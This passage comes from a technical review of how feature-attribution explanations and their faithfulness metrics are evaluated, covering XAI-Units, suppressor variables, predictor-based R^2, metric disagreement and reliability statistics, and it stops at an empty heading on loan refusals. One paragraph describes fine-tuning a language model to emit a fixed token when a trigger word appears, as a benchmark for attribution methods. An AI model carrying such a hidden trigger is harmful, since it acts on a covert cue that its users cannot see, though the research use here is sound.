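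Average sensitivity, a stability metric, ranked the random numbers first on two datasets. Klotz and colleagues explain that a large enough set of uniform random numbers changes relatively little on average from one draw to the next. On Efficient MPRT, the random numbers came well below the best method but above at least one real method on each dataset.

The last two metrics in the table remove highly ranked parts of the image and measure the effect on the prediction. Both ranked the random numbers last on every dataset, while some of the other tests gave this worthless explanation favorable results. Removal metrics still have faults on images of this kind. In one example, blacking out a patch of farmland raised the model's confidence in "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99.

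Klotz and colleagues also tested the metrics themselves with MetaQuantus, a tool that checks whether a metric's scores stay steady under small disturbances and change under large ones. Average sensitivity scored 0.68, the second-highest result of the ten metrics, although it ranked random numbers above all five real methods on two datasets. The removal metrics scored only 0.56 and 0.60. A metric can evidently be consistent and still rate the wrong explanations highest. Klotz and colleagues still consider the random logit test useful for rejecting methods that are largely independent of the model.

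### Models with planted answers

A more demanding approach is to build the model by hand, so that the evaluator knows what each feature contributes. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) did this in *XAI-Units* with small neural networks, each designed to exhibit one kind of behaviour. The paper is named after unit tests, which programmers use to check one part of a program at a time. They derived the correct scores by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero, and observing how the output changed.

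The table shows each method's mean squared error against the correct scores on five of the hand-built models, so lower is better.

| Method | Weighted sum | Conflicting features | Interaction | Meaningful zeros | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.094 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
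| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.355 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| LIME (plain linear fit) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 |

All six methods were exact on the weighted sum, which is a linear model. "Meaningful zeros" are inputs whose value of zero affects the output, such as a heart rate of zero. Gradient times input multiplies by the input's value, so it always gives them a score of zero, which explains its very large error.

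In the model with conflicting features, one feature can cancel another's effect. For example, a normal temperature is less reassuring if the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. In the hand-built network, this cancellation reduces the internal gradients to zero, so gradient-based methods give neither feature any credit. Shapley value sampling did better, probably because it also runs the model with one of the two features missing.

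Kernel SHAP's linear regression is designed to recover Shapley values, so it estimates the same quantity as Shapley value sampling if both use the same baseline. The gap between 0.355 and 0.010 on the AND model is therefore more likely to come from too few samples or different settings than from the linear approximation, which Lee and colleagues blame for Kernel SHAP's errors.

The tests also exposed a bug in Captum, a widely used software library. One model had some inputs that could not affect its class probabilities, so those inputs should have received no credit. Captum's version of DeepLIFT gave them so much credit that its error averaged 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong place. When they applied the step as DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended, the error fell to zero.

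Knowing the model does not always determine the correct scores. Suppose a credit model multiplies salary $x$ by 1 for younger applicants ($c = 0$) and by 3 for older ones ($c = 1$). For an older applicant with $x = 1$ and a baseline of zero for both features, the output is 3. Salary alone gives 1, and age alone gives 0. The remaining 2 requires both features, and the Shapley value splits it equally, giving 2 to salary and 1 to age. A benchmark's designers could just as reasonably assign all 3 to salary, since this applicant's salary has a weight of 3. The axioms allow both answers, so a method's error on a model with interactions partly reflects whether its designers and the benchmark's designers made the same choice.

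### Suppressor variables

The disagreement over answer keys is sharpest for suppressor variables. The second reading in the earlier blood-test example is one, because it only helps the model cancel the instrument's noise. Let $m$ be the level of the disease marker and $n$ the noise, independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The first reading is $x_1 = m + n$ and the second is $x_2 = n$, so the model $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers $m$ exactly.

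For a patient with $m = 1$ and $n = 2$, the readings are 3 and 2 and the output is 1. With interventional averaging, the SHAP scores are 3 for the first reading and $-2$ for the second. If the answer key describes the model, $-2$ is correct, because setting the second reading to its average of zero would raise the output from 1 to 3. But if the key lists the features associated with the disease, the second reading should score zero. *Explainable AI needs formalization* relies on the second kind of key when it objects that popular methods give importance to suppressors.

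Conditional averaging reduces the score but does not make it zero. The expected output is 0 with neither reading known, 1.5 with only the first known, 0 with only the second known and 1 with both. Learning the second reading leaves the estimate unchanged if the first is unknown and lowers it by 0.5 if the first is known, so the second reading's score is the average of the two changes, $-0.25$. This is reasonable for a measure of information, because a doctor who already has the first reading learns something from the second.

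One simple score that gives the suppressor zero is the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which is 1 for the first reading and 0 for the second. A biologist looking for signs of the disease would prefer this score, but a hospital engineer would not, because if the noise sensor failed and always returned zero, the model would report 3 for this patient instead of 1. A benchmark that counts any credit for a suppressor as an error therefore tests whether a method identifies features associated with the label. Failing this test is not evidence that the method misrepresents the model.

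### Turning an explanation into a predictor

The newest test avoids an answer key for individual scores. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, reason that a good description of a model should be enough to reconstruct its predictions. They convert each explanation into one curve per feature, $c_j$, which gives the effect of each value of feature $j$, and add the curves:

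$$g(x) = a_0 + \sum_j c_j(x_j),$$

where $a_0$ sets the average level. The explanation's grade is $R^2$, the share of the variance in the model's predictions that $g$ reproduces on data it has not seen. A grade of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average prediction, and a negative grade is worse than that.

SHAP and LIME give scores for individual cases, so Selbæk and Hammer sort the cases by feature value, divide them into 20 groups and average the scores in each group. They compare both methods with partial dependence plots, which show the model's average output as one feature varies, and accumulated local effects, which add up small changes in the output among cases with similar feature values.

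To show that the grade depends on the explanation, they also graded two worthless versions of each explanation. One shuffles the heights along each curve, which keeps the size of the effects but assigns them to the wrong feature values. The other replaces the heights with random numbers of similar size. The table shows the average $R^2$ over 13 real datasets and four types of model.

| Explanation | Intact | Shuffled | Random |
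|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 | −0.617 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | −0.741 | −0.693 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | −0.380 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | −0.196 |

A short calculation shows why the damaged versions score below zero. If the model's predictions have variance $V$, and a false predictor has the same average, variance $s^2V$ and no correlation with them, its mean squared error is $V + s^2V$. Its $R^2$ is therefore $-s^2$, so false curves that vary more score lower. LIME's score falls less than the others because its curves are flatter, as Selbæk and Hammer also point out. The size of the fall therefore doesn't show how informative the original explanation was.

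Another control applied the same grouping directly to the model's predictions, without any explanation, and fitted a weight to each curve. Its average $R^2$ was 0.781, compared with 0.805 for partial dependence, 0.806 for accumulated local effects and 0.823 for SHAP, all with fitted weights. Selbæk and Hammer emphasise that the control came last, but its difference from accumulated local effects was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Most of the $R^2$ in this version can therefore come from the general relation between feature values and predictions, without any attributions.

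Predicting a new case by averaging the total SHAP scores of similar cases is a poor test of those scores. Completeness fixes each total regardless of how the credit is divided among the features, so invented scores with the same totals would produce the same result.

Because the test averages scores over many cases, it can give accurate attributions a low grade. Let $f = x_1x_2$, where each feature is independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The exact SHAP score of each feature is $x_1x_2/2$. For either value of one feature, the scores average zero over the two values of the other, so both curves are flat and $R^2$ is 0. Selbæk and Hammer recommend reporting, alongside the grade, the share of the model's variance that partial dependence curves reproduce. When features are independent, no sum of one-feature curves can reproduce a larger share. In the example this share is also 0,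 so the low grade comes from the interaction. When features are dependent, the share is no longer an upper limit, and 48 per cent of the results for the other methods on real data exceeded it.

The test also gives a better score to methods that credit suppressors. In the blood-test example, the SHAP curves are $x_1$ and $-x_2$, which add up exactly to the model's output, so $R^2$ is 1. If an evaluator replaced the second curve with zero to match an answer key based on association, the remaining curve would differ from the model's output by $n$, and $R^2$ would fall to 0.

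Selbæk and Hammer then used damaged explanations to test six evaluation metrics. They added increasing amounts of noise to each curve, in multiples of the curve's standard deviation, and also included the shuffled version. For each metric, the table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the intact explanation scored better than the damaged one, with 50% expected by chance.

| Metric | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 1 | Noise of 2 | Shuffled |
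|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0 | 98.7 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Predictor-based $R^2$ | 93.2 | 96.2 | 98.1 | 99.5 |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.7 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 95.6 |
| Infidelity | 75.7 | 88.7 | 96.2 | 34.7 |
| Sparseness | 36.8 | 36.1 | 36.4 | 29.1 |
| Complexity | 34.1 | 33.3 | 33.8 | 28.3 |

Faithfulness correlation did as well as the new metric. It replaces random groups of features with their averages and checks whether the output changes in line with the features' scores. Infidelity usually rated the shuffled explanation better than the real one. Sparseness and complexity rated the damaged version better at every level. Both give better ratings to explanations that concentrate their scores on a few features, and noise tends to inflate some features' scores relative to the rest.

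Max-sensitivity did well largely because the test damaged the curves with noise. Noise makes the curves jagged, which max-sensitivity detects easily because it measures the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly. Like other stability metrics, it would have given its best score to a constant explanation. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that damaging the scores themselves instead of the curves might have changed the metrics' ranking.

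### From constructed cases to trained models

Failure on a constructed case is stronger evidence than success. If a method cannot handle two conflicting features in a tiny network, we should not assume that it can in a large one. A perfect score on a weighted sum, which has no interactions, is little evidence that a method works on a model with many. The Captum error also matters outside the benchmark because the same code runs on real models.

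The size of an error is less likely to carry over to trained networks. When Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the conflicting-features data, the error of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.175 to 0.060, while Kernel SHAP's rose from 0.470 to 0.574. They suspect that a trained network spreads the conflict over many units, so the gradients seldom vanish completely. The correct attributions are also less certain for these networks, because training may not reproduce the intended behaviour.

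Lee and colleagues trained two kinds of network to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds and measured how much of the attribution fell on the shape. It was about 95 per cent for a convolutional network and about 70 per cent for a vision transformer. The lower figure could mean that the attributions were wrong, or that the transformer really used the background. Lee and colleagues favour an explanation of the second kind, but the score alone is not enough to tell which is right.

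A method that wins on synthetic data can even lose on real data. On the five synthetic datasets with independent features, Selbæk and Hammer found that SHAP's $R^2$ was 0.005 below that of partial dependence, and SHAP lost on all five. On the 13 real datasets, where features depend on one another, SHAP was ahead by 0.096 on average and won on 12. The researchers excluded one dataset from the real-data comparison because partial dependence failed so badly on it for one model that it dominated the averages.

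Planting a known behaviour in an existing model brings the test closer to real use. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to answer with a fixed token whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt, then measured how much of the attribution fell on that word. Deleting one token at a time scored 0.078 on the first version and a perfect 1.000 on a second version trained to respond to the trigger more reliably. Shapley value sampling rose from 0.057 to 0.669, while Integrated Gradients scored close to zero on both. The absolute scores depended mainly on how reliably the model responded to the trigger, but the five methods kept the same order on both versions, which makes the ranking more credible, at least for behaviour that depends on a single word.

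## Whether evaluation metrics agree with one another

Two evaluation metrics can rank the same explanations in opposite orders without either being wrong, although some metrics did give wrong results in the tests with random numbers.

Suppose a lender scores applicants with $s = 0.6\max(a, b) + 0.4c$, where $a$ is a payslip, $b$ is a tax return and $c$ is a clean payment record. Each equals 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not. An applicant with all three gets a score of 1. The table compares two rationales for that score, the payslip alone and the payment record alone.

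| Rationale | Score with only the rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without the rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| payslip, $\{a\}$ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| payment record, $\{c\}$ | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Sufficiency measures how much of the score a feature supports by itself, and it ranks the payslip higher. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score drops when a feature is removed. It ranks the payment record higher, because the tax return makes up for a missing payslip but nothing makes up for a missing payment record. The calculation is exact, and an applicant without a payslip is an ordinary input, so neither noise nor unusual data can explain the disagreement.

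### Three choices in every metric

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) calls two metrics rank-non-equivalent if they rank at least one pair of explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Metrics that rarely conflict can therefore still be rank-non-equivalent. The lender's model shows that sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent.

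Shanklin and colleagues prove the same for every pairing of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, using one model with four features. The model's output is 20 when all four are present, and removing them one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The infidelity test removes single features, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each attribution's two highest-scoring features as the rationale.

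| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one metric. The first gives the exact effect of removing each feature on its own, so its infidelity is zero. But it has the worst sufficiency, because features 1 and 2 produce an output of only 1 without the others. Adding a feature never lowers this model's output, so erratic model behaviour does not explain the disagreement.

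To locate such differences, Shanklin and colleagues write the grade of an explanation $e$ as

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega)\bigr].$$

Here $\nu$ determines which altered inputs the metric compares with the original, $\ell$ evaluates the model's response to each comparison $\omega$, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results into one number. Eight existing metrics can be rewritten in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

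| Metric | Altered inputs | Response that earns a good grade | How results are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random changes | change in output close to the predicted change | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of features replaced | larger falls for sets with larger total scores | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | rationale removed | large fall | one comparison |
| AOPC | growing sets of top features removed | large fall | average |
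| PGI | noise added to top features | large change in either direction | average |
| Sufficiency | everything except the rationale removed | small fall | one comparison |
| Insertion | growing sets of top features restored | high output | average |
| PGU | noise added to the other features | small change | average |

Comprehensiveness and AOPC both give higher scores for larger drops in the model's output, and differ only in which inputs they test. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation can rank attributions differently even on identical inputs, because infidelity averages the squared differences between the attributions and the output drops, while faithfulness correlation measures how linearly the two are related. For the earlier linear model $3x_1 + 2x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, removing each feature in turn lowers the output by 3 and 2. An attribution of $(6, 4)$ has the right order and proportions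 but doubles both values, while $(2, 3)$ has the wrong order but is closer to the actual drops. Infidelity, where lower is better, is 6.5 for the first attribution and 1 for the second, but their correlations of $+1$ and $-1$ reverse that ranking.

Even two versions of one metric can disagree in this way. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) uses a form of infidelity that first multiplies the attribution by the best-fitting constant. With that step, $(6, 4)$ scores 0 and $(2, 3)$ scores about 0.96, which reverses the preference. Readers therefore need to know which form a paper used when it reports "infidelity".

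Shanklin and colleagues argue that such differences arise because an explanation's claim is left unstated. A rationale can mean that the prediction depends on these features, or that these features are enough to support it. An attribution can be a forecast of how the output will change, or only a ranking. An explanation is faithful if its claim is accurate, so someone has to decide what the claim is before a metric can test it. Shanklin and colleagues contrast this with two other possible sources of disagreement. People might have different ideas of what faithfulness is, for instance whether an explanation must match the model's internal computation or only its outputs. Or they might agree on what to measure but estimate it differently.

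The argument is convincing for the lender's model, where both metrics are exact and it is easy to state what each one measures. It is weaker as an account of the whole literature. Shanklin and colleagues include only metrics computed from a fixed model's outputs on the original and altered inputs, which excludes tests that retrain the model or randomise its weights. The eight metrics therefore share a standard of accuracy partly because of how they were selected.

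The framework also doesn't show whether the choices it exposes are good ones. A metric could satisfy all of the framework's formal conditions and still reward rationales whose removal makes no difference. Shanklin and colleagues accept that each choice needs a separate justification, and they try to justify the choices for lenders' refusal notices.

### Reliability tests borrowed from psychology

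Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, measured how much metrics disagree on ordinary models, using statistics that psychologists use to check personality and ability tests. In their analogy, the neural network is the person being tested, each attribution method is a test, and each image is a rater who administers the tests. The evaluation metric produces the scores.

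The comparison used a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and the collection's 10,000 test images. It covered four attribution methods, plus an edge detector as a control that ignores the network. The metrics were AOPC with the highest-scoring pixels removed first, AOPC with the lowest-scoring removed first, and a "faithfulness" score, which is the correlation between pixels' attributions and the changes in output when each pixel is altered on its own.

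Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different images give the same ranking of methods. Tomsett and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give about 0. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for highest-first AOPC after 100 removals, with the dataset's average colour as the replacement. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose consistently poor results had made the rankings look more alike. With random colours as the replacement and no edge detector, it was 0.13. The faithfulness score ranged from 0.04 to 0.18.

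A low alpha means that a method's average grade is a poor guide to whether it will be the best method for the next image. It does not prove that the metric is noisy, because one method might explain images of frogs better and another images of trucks. An accurate metric would then also rank them differently from image to image.

Inter-method reliability measures whether the images on which one method scores well are also the images on which the others do. The average correlation between pairs of methods ranged from 0.13 to 0.67. Highest-first AOPC had the highest values, at 0.47 or above, and the faithfulness score had the lowest. A metric that ignored the attribution and scored only the image would get a perfect 1, so a high value does not by itself show that a metric is sound. The Yelp reviews in an earlier section showed that the limits on AOPC depend on how the model responds to removals,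 so images on which the output falls easily can raise the scores of every method together.

Internal consistency, the extent to which different metrics agree, is the most direct evidence of whether they measure the same thing. The table shows rank correlations between metrics across the 10,000 images, calculated separately for each method.

| Pair of metrics | Gradient size | Gradient times input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
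|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness and highest-first AOPC | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Faithfulness and lowest-first AOPC | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| Highest-first and lowest-first AOPC | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Highest-first AOPC, average colour and random colours | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Deep Taylor decomposition passes relevance backwards through the network, layer by layer. Lower is better for lowest-first AOPC, so the negative numbers in the second row indicate slight agreement and the positive ones in the third row indicate disagreement. For SHAP, images that scored well on one version of AOPC tended to score badly on the other. A likely reason is that some images lose their class score quickly whichever pixels the evaluator removes, which raises both AOPC values.

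The two versions of AOPC also ranked the methods differently overall. On the highest-first version, gradient times input came first with the average colour, and SHAP came first with random colours. On the lowest-first version, gradient times input came last, and the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best.

Tomsett and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that an edge detector gives low scores to large patches of even colour, and replacing those patches with the average colour removes little that the network needs. The second is that gradient times input and SHAP give negative scores to evidence against the predicted class, so the lowest-first version removes that evidence first. The network was already more than 99 per cent confident on 59 per cent of the images, so removing contrary evidence could hardly raise its confidence on those. On the 1,600 images where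 its confidence was 80 per cent or less, both methods did better than a random order.

All these figures come from one network and one dataset. Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof that metrics can be unreliable, not as estimates of how unreliable metrics usually are.

### More metrics and more datasets

Gevaert and colleagues ran a broader version of the study, with 14 attribution methods and 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets. They found relatively low correlations between most pairs of metrics, which they interpret as a sign that the metrics measure different properties. Versions of the same metric that differed only in how they masked pixels agreed much better, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.92 on ImageNet.

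They also found strong negative correlations between the highest-first and lowest-first versions of a metric, and recommended computing only one because the other is largely redundant. Two metrics can be redundant and still disagree, since a metric and its negative contain the same information but rank every pair of explanations in opposite order.

Both studies calculated these correlations across images, one method at a time, so the results show whether metrics agree on which images a method explains well. Metrics can disagree about that and still agree on which method is better, which is what someone choosing between methods wants to know. Suppose one metric gives method X scores of 11, 12 and 13 on three images and method Y scores of 1, 2 and 3, while another gives X 13, 12 and 11 and Y 3, 2 and 1. The correlation between the metrics is −1 for both methods, yet both metrics rank X above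 Y on every image. Low correlations are good evidence that metrics respond to different things, but they don't establish that the metrics would rank methods differently.

In direct comparisons between methods, the recommended method varies with both the metric and the dataset. DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values by averaging the results of DeepLIFT, a method that takes less compute, over many baselines. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60 to 80 per cent of images by most metrics. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST's handwritten digits DeepLIFT won on a majority of images by almost every metric, even though DeepSHAP has the stronger theoretical basis.

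On the larger images, GradCAM and Kernel SHAP did well on some metrics, while DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and expected gradients did well on others. Gevaert and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how fine the maps are. GradCAM and Kernel SHAP produce broad regions and the other three methods score individual pixels, so the size of the areas a metric removes can be enough to favour one group. In the 2024 published version, they add that results of the weight-randomisation test also vary significantly between datasets.

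In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 tabular datasets. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and uses the change in output as that feature's score. They trained three kinds of model and grouped the results by the models' accuracy. The table shows three of their metrics for one of the largest groups, using only cases that all three models classified correctly.

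| Metric | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Average sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.17 | 1.11 | 0.13 |

The faithfulness estimate and selectivity are both meant to measure faithfulness. Feature ablation scores far better than LIME on the faithfulness estimate, but selectivity, which removes features in order of importance, hardly distinguishes the three methods. The methods may rank the features about equally well despite giving them different scores, or selectivity may be insensitive to real differences. The benchmark compares only the three methods, with no random ranking as a control, so it cannot show which explanation is correct.

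Pereira and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between the complexity metric and the number of features in a dataset. Complexity is the entropy of the attribution, and its maximum is the natural logarithm of the number of features. An attribution that treats all features equally therefore scores 1.39 with four features and 5.01 with 150. Some differences between datasets that look like differences in explanation quality may only reflect the number of features.

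### Grading the metrics

If metrics disagree, an evaluator needs a way to decide which to trust. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) starts with a review that describes "a cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's explanation of the classifier's output ranked last of four by sufficiency but first by another metric, the share of words that must be removed before the predicted class changes.

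They propose to grade a metric by its diagnosticity. If $u$ and $v$ are two explanations of the same output, and $u$ is the more faithful, the diagnosticity of a metric $F$ is

$$D(F) = P(F \text{ prefers } u \mid u \text{ is more faithful than } v).$$

Chan and colleagues paired explanations from real methods with random scores, because nobody knows for certain which of two real explanations is more faithful. They assumed the real explanation was almost always more faithful than the random one. The table gives average results over three text datasets, with 8,000 pairs for each dataset and model.

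| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT (%) | Diagnosticity, convolutional network (%) | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class changes when the top word is removed | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |
| Share of words removed before the class changes | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39.4 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Correlation with single-word removals | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87.1 |
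| Correlation as words are added back | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87.1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which had the best averages and needed few model runs. The results in the first row are very low because removing one word seldom changes the class. Both explanations therefore usually get the same grade, and a tie counts as a failure. The metric is uninformative for most inputs, but the low results do not mean that it usually grades random scores higher.

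The other percentages are harder to interpret than they look. Suppose that in a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs the real explanation is no better than the random one. Let $Q$ be the probability that the metric prefers the real explanation in those pairs. The measured result is then

$$(1 - \varepsilon)\,D + \varepsilon\,Q,$$

which differs from the true diagnosticity by at most $\varepsilon$. Chan and colleagues use this bound to justify their method, on the assumption that $\varepsilon$ is small. But if a quarter of the real explanations were worse than random, a perfect metric would score 75 per cent, about what comprehensiveness scored. The experiment can't separate the metric's faults from those of the attribution methods.

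The choice of real explanations may also favour some metrics. One of the methods in the pool scores each word by how much the model's confidence falls when that word is removed, and LIME also works by removing words. Metrics that remove words are likely to give both methods high scores.

Telling a real explanation from random scores is easier than choosing between two plausible explanations. Sufficiency ranked the real explanation higher in about three-quarters of the pairs, and the share-of-words metric did so in about two-thirds, yet the two metrics gave opposite results for LIME's explanation of the cop story.

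Changing the model can make it more certain which of two explanations is more faithful. Zaman and Srivastava did this for written explanations in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), editing what a language model had learned so that they would know which explanation matched its reasoning. The metrics' diagnosticity varied between tasks and models. The labels in such a test are correct only if the edit works as intended, and a model that gives the intended answer may still reach it through different reasoning.

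MetaQuantus, the tool that Klotz and colleagues used, needs no such labels. It disturbs the inputs or the model and checks how a metric's grades, and its ranking of the attribution methods, respond. A metric can do well on this test and still give random numbers better grades than real attributions, as the result for average sensitivity showed. Tomsett and colleagues also point out that a reliable metric is not necessarily valid.

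### Noise, different targets and flawed metrics

Two metrics can disagree because of noise, because they measure different things, or because one of them is flawed, and each cause leaves different evidence.

An evaluator can detect noise by repeating a measurement with new random draws. Gevaert and colleagues did this for Sensitivity-n, which removes random sets of $n$ pixels and correlates the drop in the model's output with each set's total attribution. A large ImageNet photograph has 50,176 pixels, so the usual 100 random sets cover very few of the possible combinations. The team ran the metric 100 times on each of 256 images and calculated a signal-to-noise ratio, the square of the average grade divided by the variance of the grades. Removing groups of neighbouring pixels instead of single pixels made this ratio much higher on large images. If two metrics disagree less as the number of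 draws grows, noise caused at least part of their disagreement.

Repeating the evaluation does not remove a disagreement caused by a difference in targets, as the lender's exact calculation shows, but the disagreement can still be informative. If a payslip has good sufficiency and zero comprehensiveness, something else in the application must be able to substitute for it. If the rationale is allowed to contain both the payslip and the tax return, its sufficiency is 0.4 and its comprehensiveness 0.6, and both metrics now rank it above the payment record. The evaluator can look for the causes of a disagreement by changing one of the three choices at a time, for example by keeping the altered inputs and replacing the correlation with an average gap.

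To show that a metric is flawed, an evaluator needs a case where the correct ranking is known, as when one explanation ignores the model. The edge detector ignores the model, yet it scored well on lowest-first AOPC. That metric measures whether an explanation finds pixels the network can do without, and the edge detector had found such pixels, but its score doesn't show that it describes the network. A control like this shows which conclusions a score can't support, and the evaluator still has to work out whether the metric or the conclusion is at fault.

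Agreement needs the same scrutiny. Pereira and colleagues suspect that feature ablation scored so well on the faithfulness estimate because the method and the metric both change features and record the effect on the output. If both used the same replacement values and removed one feature at a time, the metric would correlate feature ablation's scores with themselves, giving exactly 1 for any model.

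Several metrics can share a bias when they rely on the same way of removing features. Suppose a tumour classifier's confidence falls by 0.2 when an evaluator blacks out the tumour, because the surrounding tissue also shows signs of disease. It falls by 0.4 when she blacks out a piece of healthy bone, only because a black patch there looks unlike any scan in the training data. Comprehensiveness, AOPC and faithfulness correlation would all give a higher score to an explanation that ranks the bone above the tumour. Their agreement adds no evidence, since all three use the same two misleading measurements. If she replaced each region with realistic tissue instead and the explanation favouring the bone still scored higher, she would have better reason to think that the classifier was using the bone.

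## Choosing and reporting metrics for a given use

Two sound metrics can rank explanations in opposite orders, so users have to decide what they want to know before picking a score. Sarpong and Commey list misreadings from published papers that skipped this step, such as treating an attribution as the effect of raising a feature by one unit, or as a measure of the feature's importance for the phenomenon behind the data.

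### From the question to the score

| Question | Score or direct test | Choices to make first |
|---|---|---|
| Which input should this person change? | Run the model on the changes she could make | Which changes are possible, alone or together |
| Does the model use this feature at all? | Vary only this feature, across many different inputs | Which inputs and values to try |
| How much did each feature contribute to the gap from a reference case? | Baseline Shapley or interventional SHAP | The reference case or group |
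| Which features carry information about the outcome? | Conditional SHAP, averaged over several models | How to estimate the conditional averages |
| Which features are enough to support this output? | Sufficiency, or an abductive explanation | What may replace the other features |
| What reason should a lender give a refused customer? | Depends on the legal standard | The reference, and how to treat joint effects |

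If changing a feature changes even one output, the model uses that feature, but no number of unchanged outputs proves that the model ignores it, because it may matter for some other input. In the lender's model from the previous section, removing the payslip has no effect for an applicant with a tax return but lowers the score of an applicant without one, so a test of whether the model uses the payslip has to include both kinds of applicant. Such a test also covers only the feature itself. A lender that drops age but keeps the length of the credit history will pass a test for age, even if its decisions still follow age closely.

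Tests with similar procedures can measure different things. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argue that ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, measures whether an attribution found everything useful for the task. A good attribution can do badly on ROAR because features with negative scores stay in the data. Some of these features are parts of the object that also count as evidence for another class, and the retrained model learns from them. Retraining on only the top-ranked features instead tests whether the attribution found features that influence the model's decisions. In their example with Integrated Gradients, retraining on the top-ranked tenth of the features gave over 20 per cent higher accuracy than retraining on the lowest-ranked tenth.

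The fastest version fine-tunes only the model's final layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, it is about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also stays closer to the original model, but the shape of the kept region can still leak the label.

### When one score is enough

The choice of score hardly matters for some models, such as additive ones. As earlier sections showed, completeness and linearity determine every score in an additive model once the baseline input $b$ is fixed. Feature $j$ gets $\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - f_j(b_j)$, where $f_j$ is the model's term for that feature. Setting the feature to its baseline value lowers the output by $\phi_j$ whatever the other features are, so removing features one at a time gives the same scores as Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients.

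Removal metrics stop disagreeing as well, provided they use the same baseline. For a rationale $E$,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \sum_{j \in E}\phi_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(b) - \sum_{j \in E}\phi_j.$$

Any change to a rationale that raises comprehensiveness lowers sufficiency by the same amount, and both count as improvements. The two metrics therefore always rank rationales in the same order, so reporting both adds no information.

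The agreement depends on the scale of the model's output. Logistic regression is additive in the log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for a probability $p$, but not in the probability. With a single baseline, converting to probabilities changes the sizes of the features' scores but not their order. Conditional averaging breaks the agreement, because learning one feature's value then changes the estimates of the others. An applicant who wants to know how a different value of feature $j$ would change the output still needs the whole curve $f_j$.

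A user can check whether two features interact by removing them together. If the output falls by more or less than the sum of the falls from removing each one alone, the model is not additive, and the user has to decide how to divide the difference between the two features.

### Reasons for a refused loan

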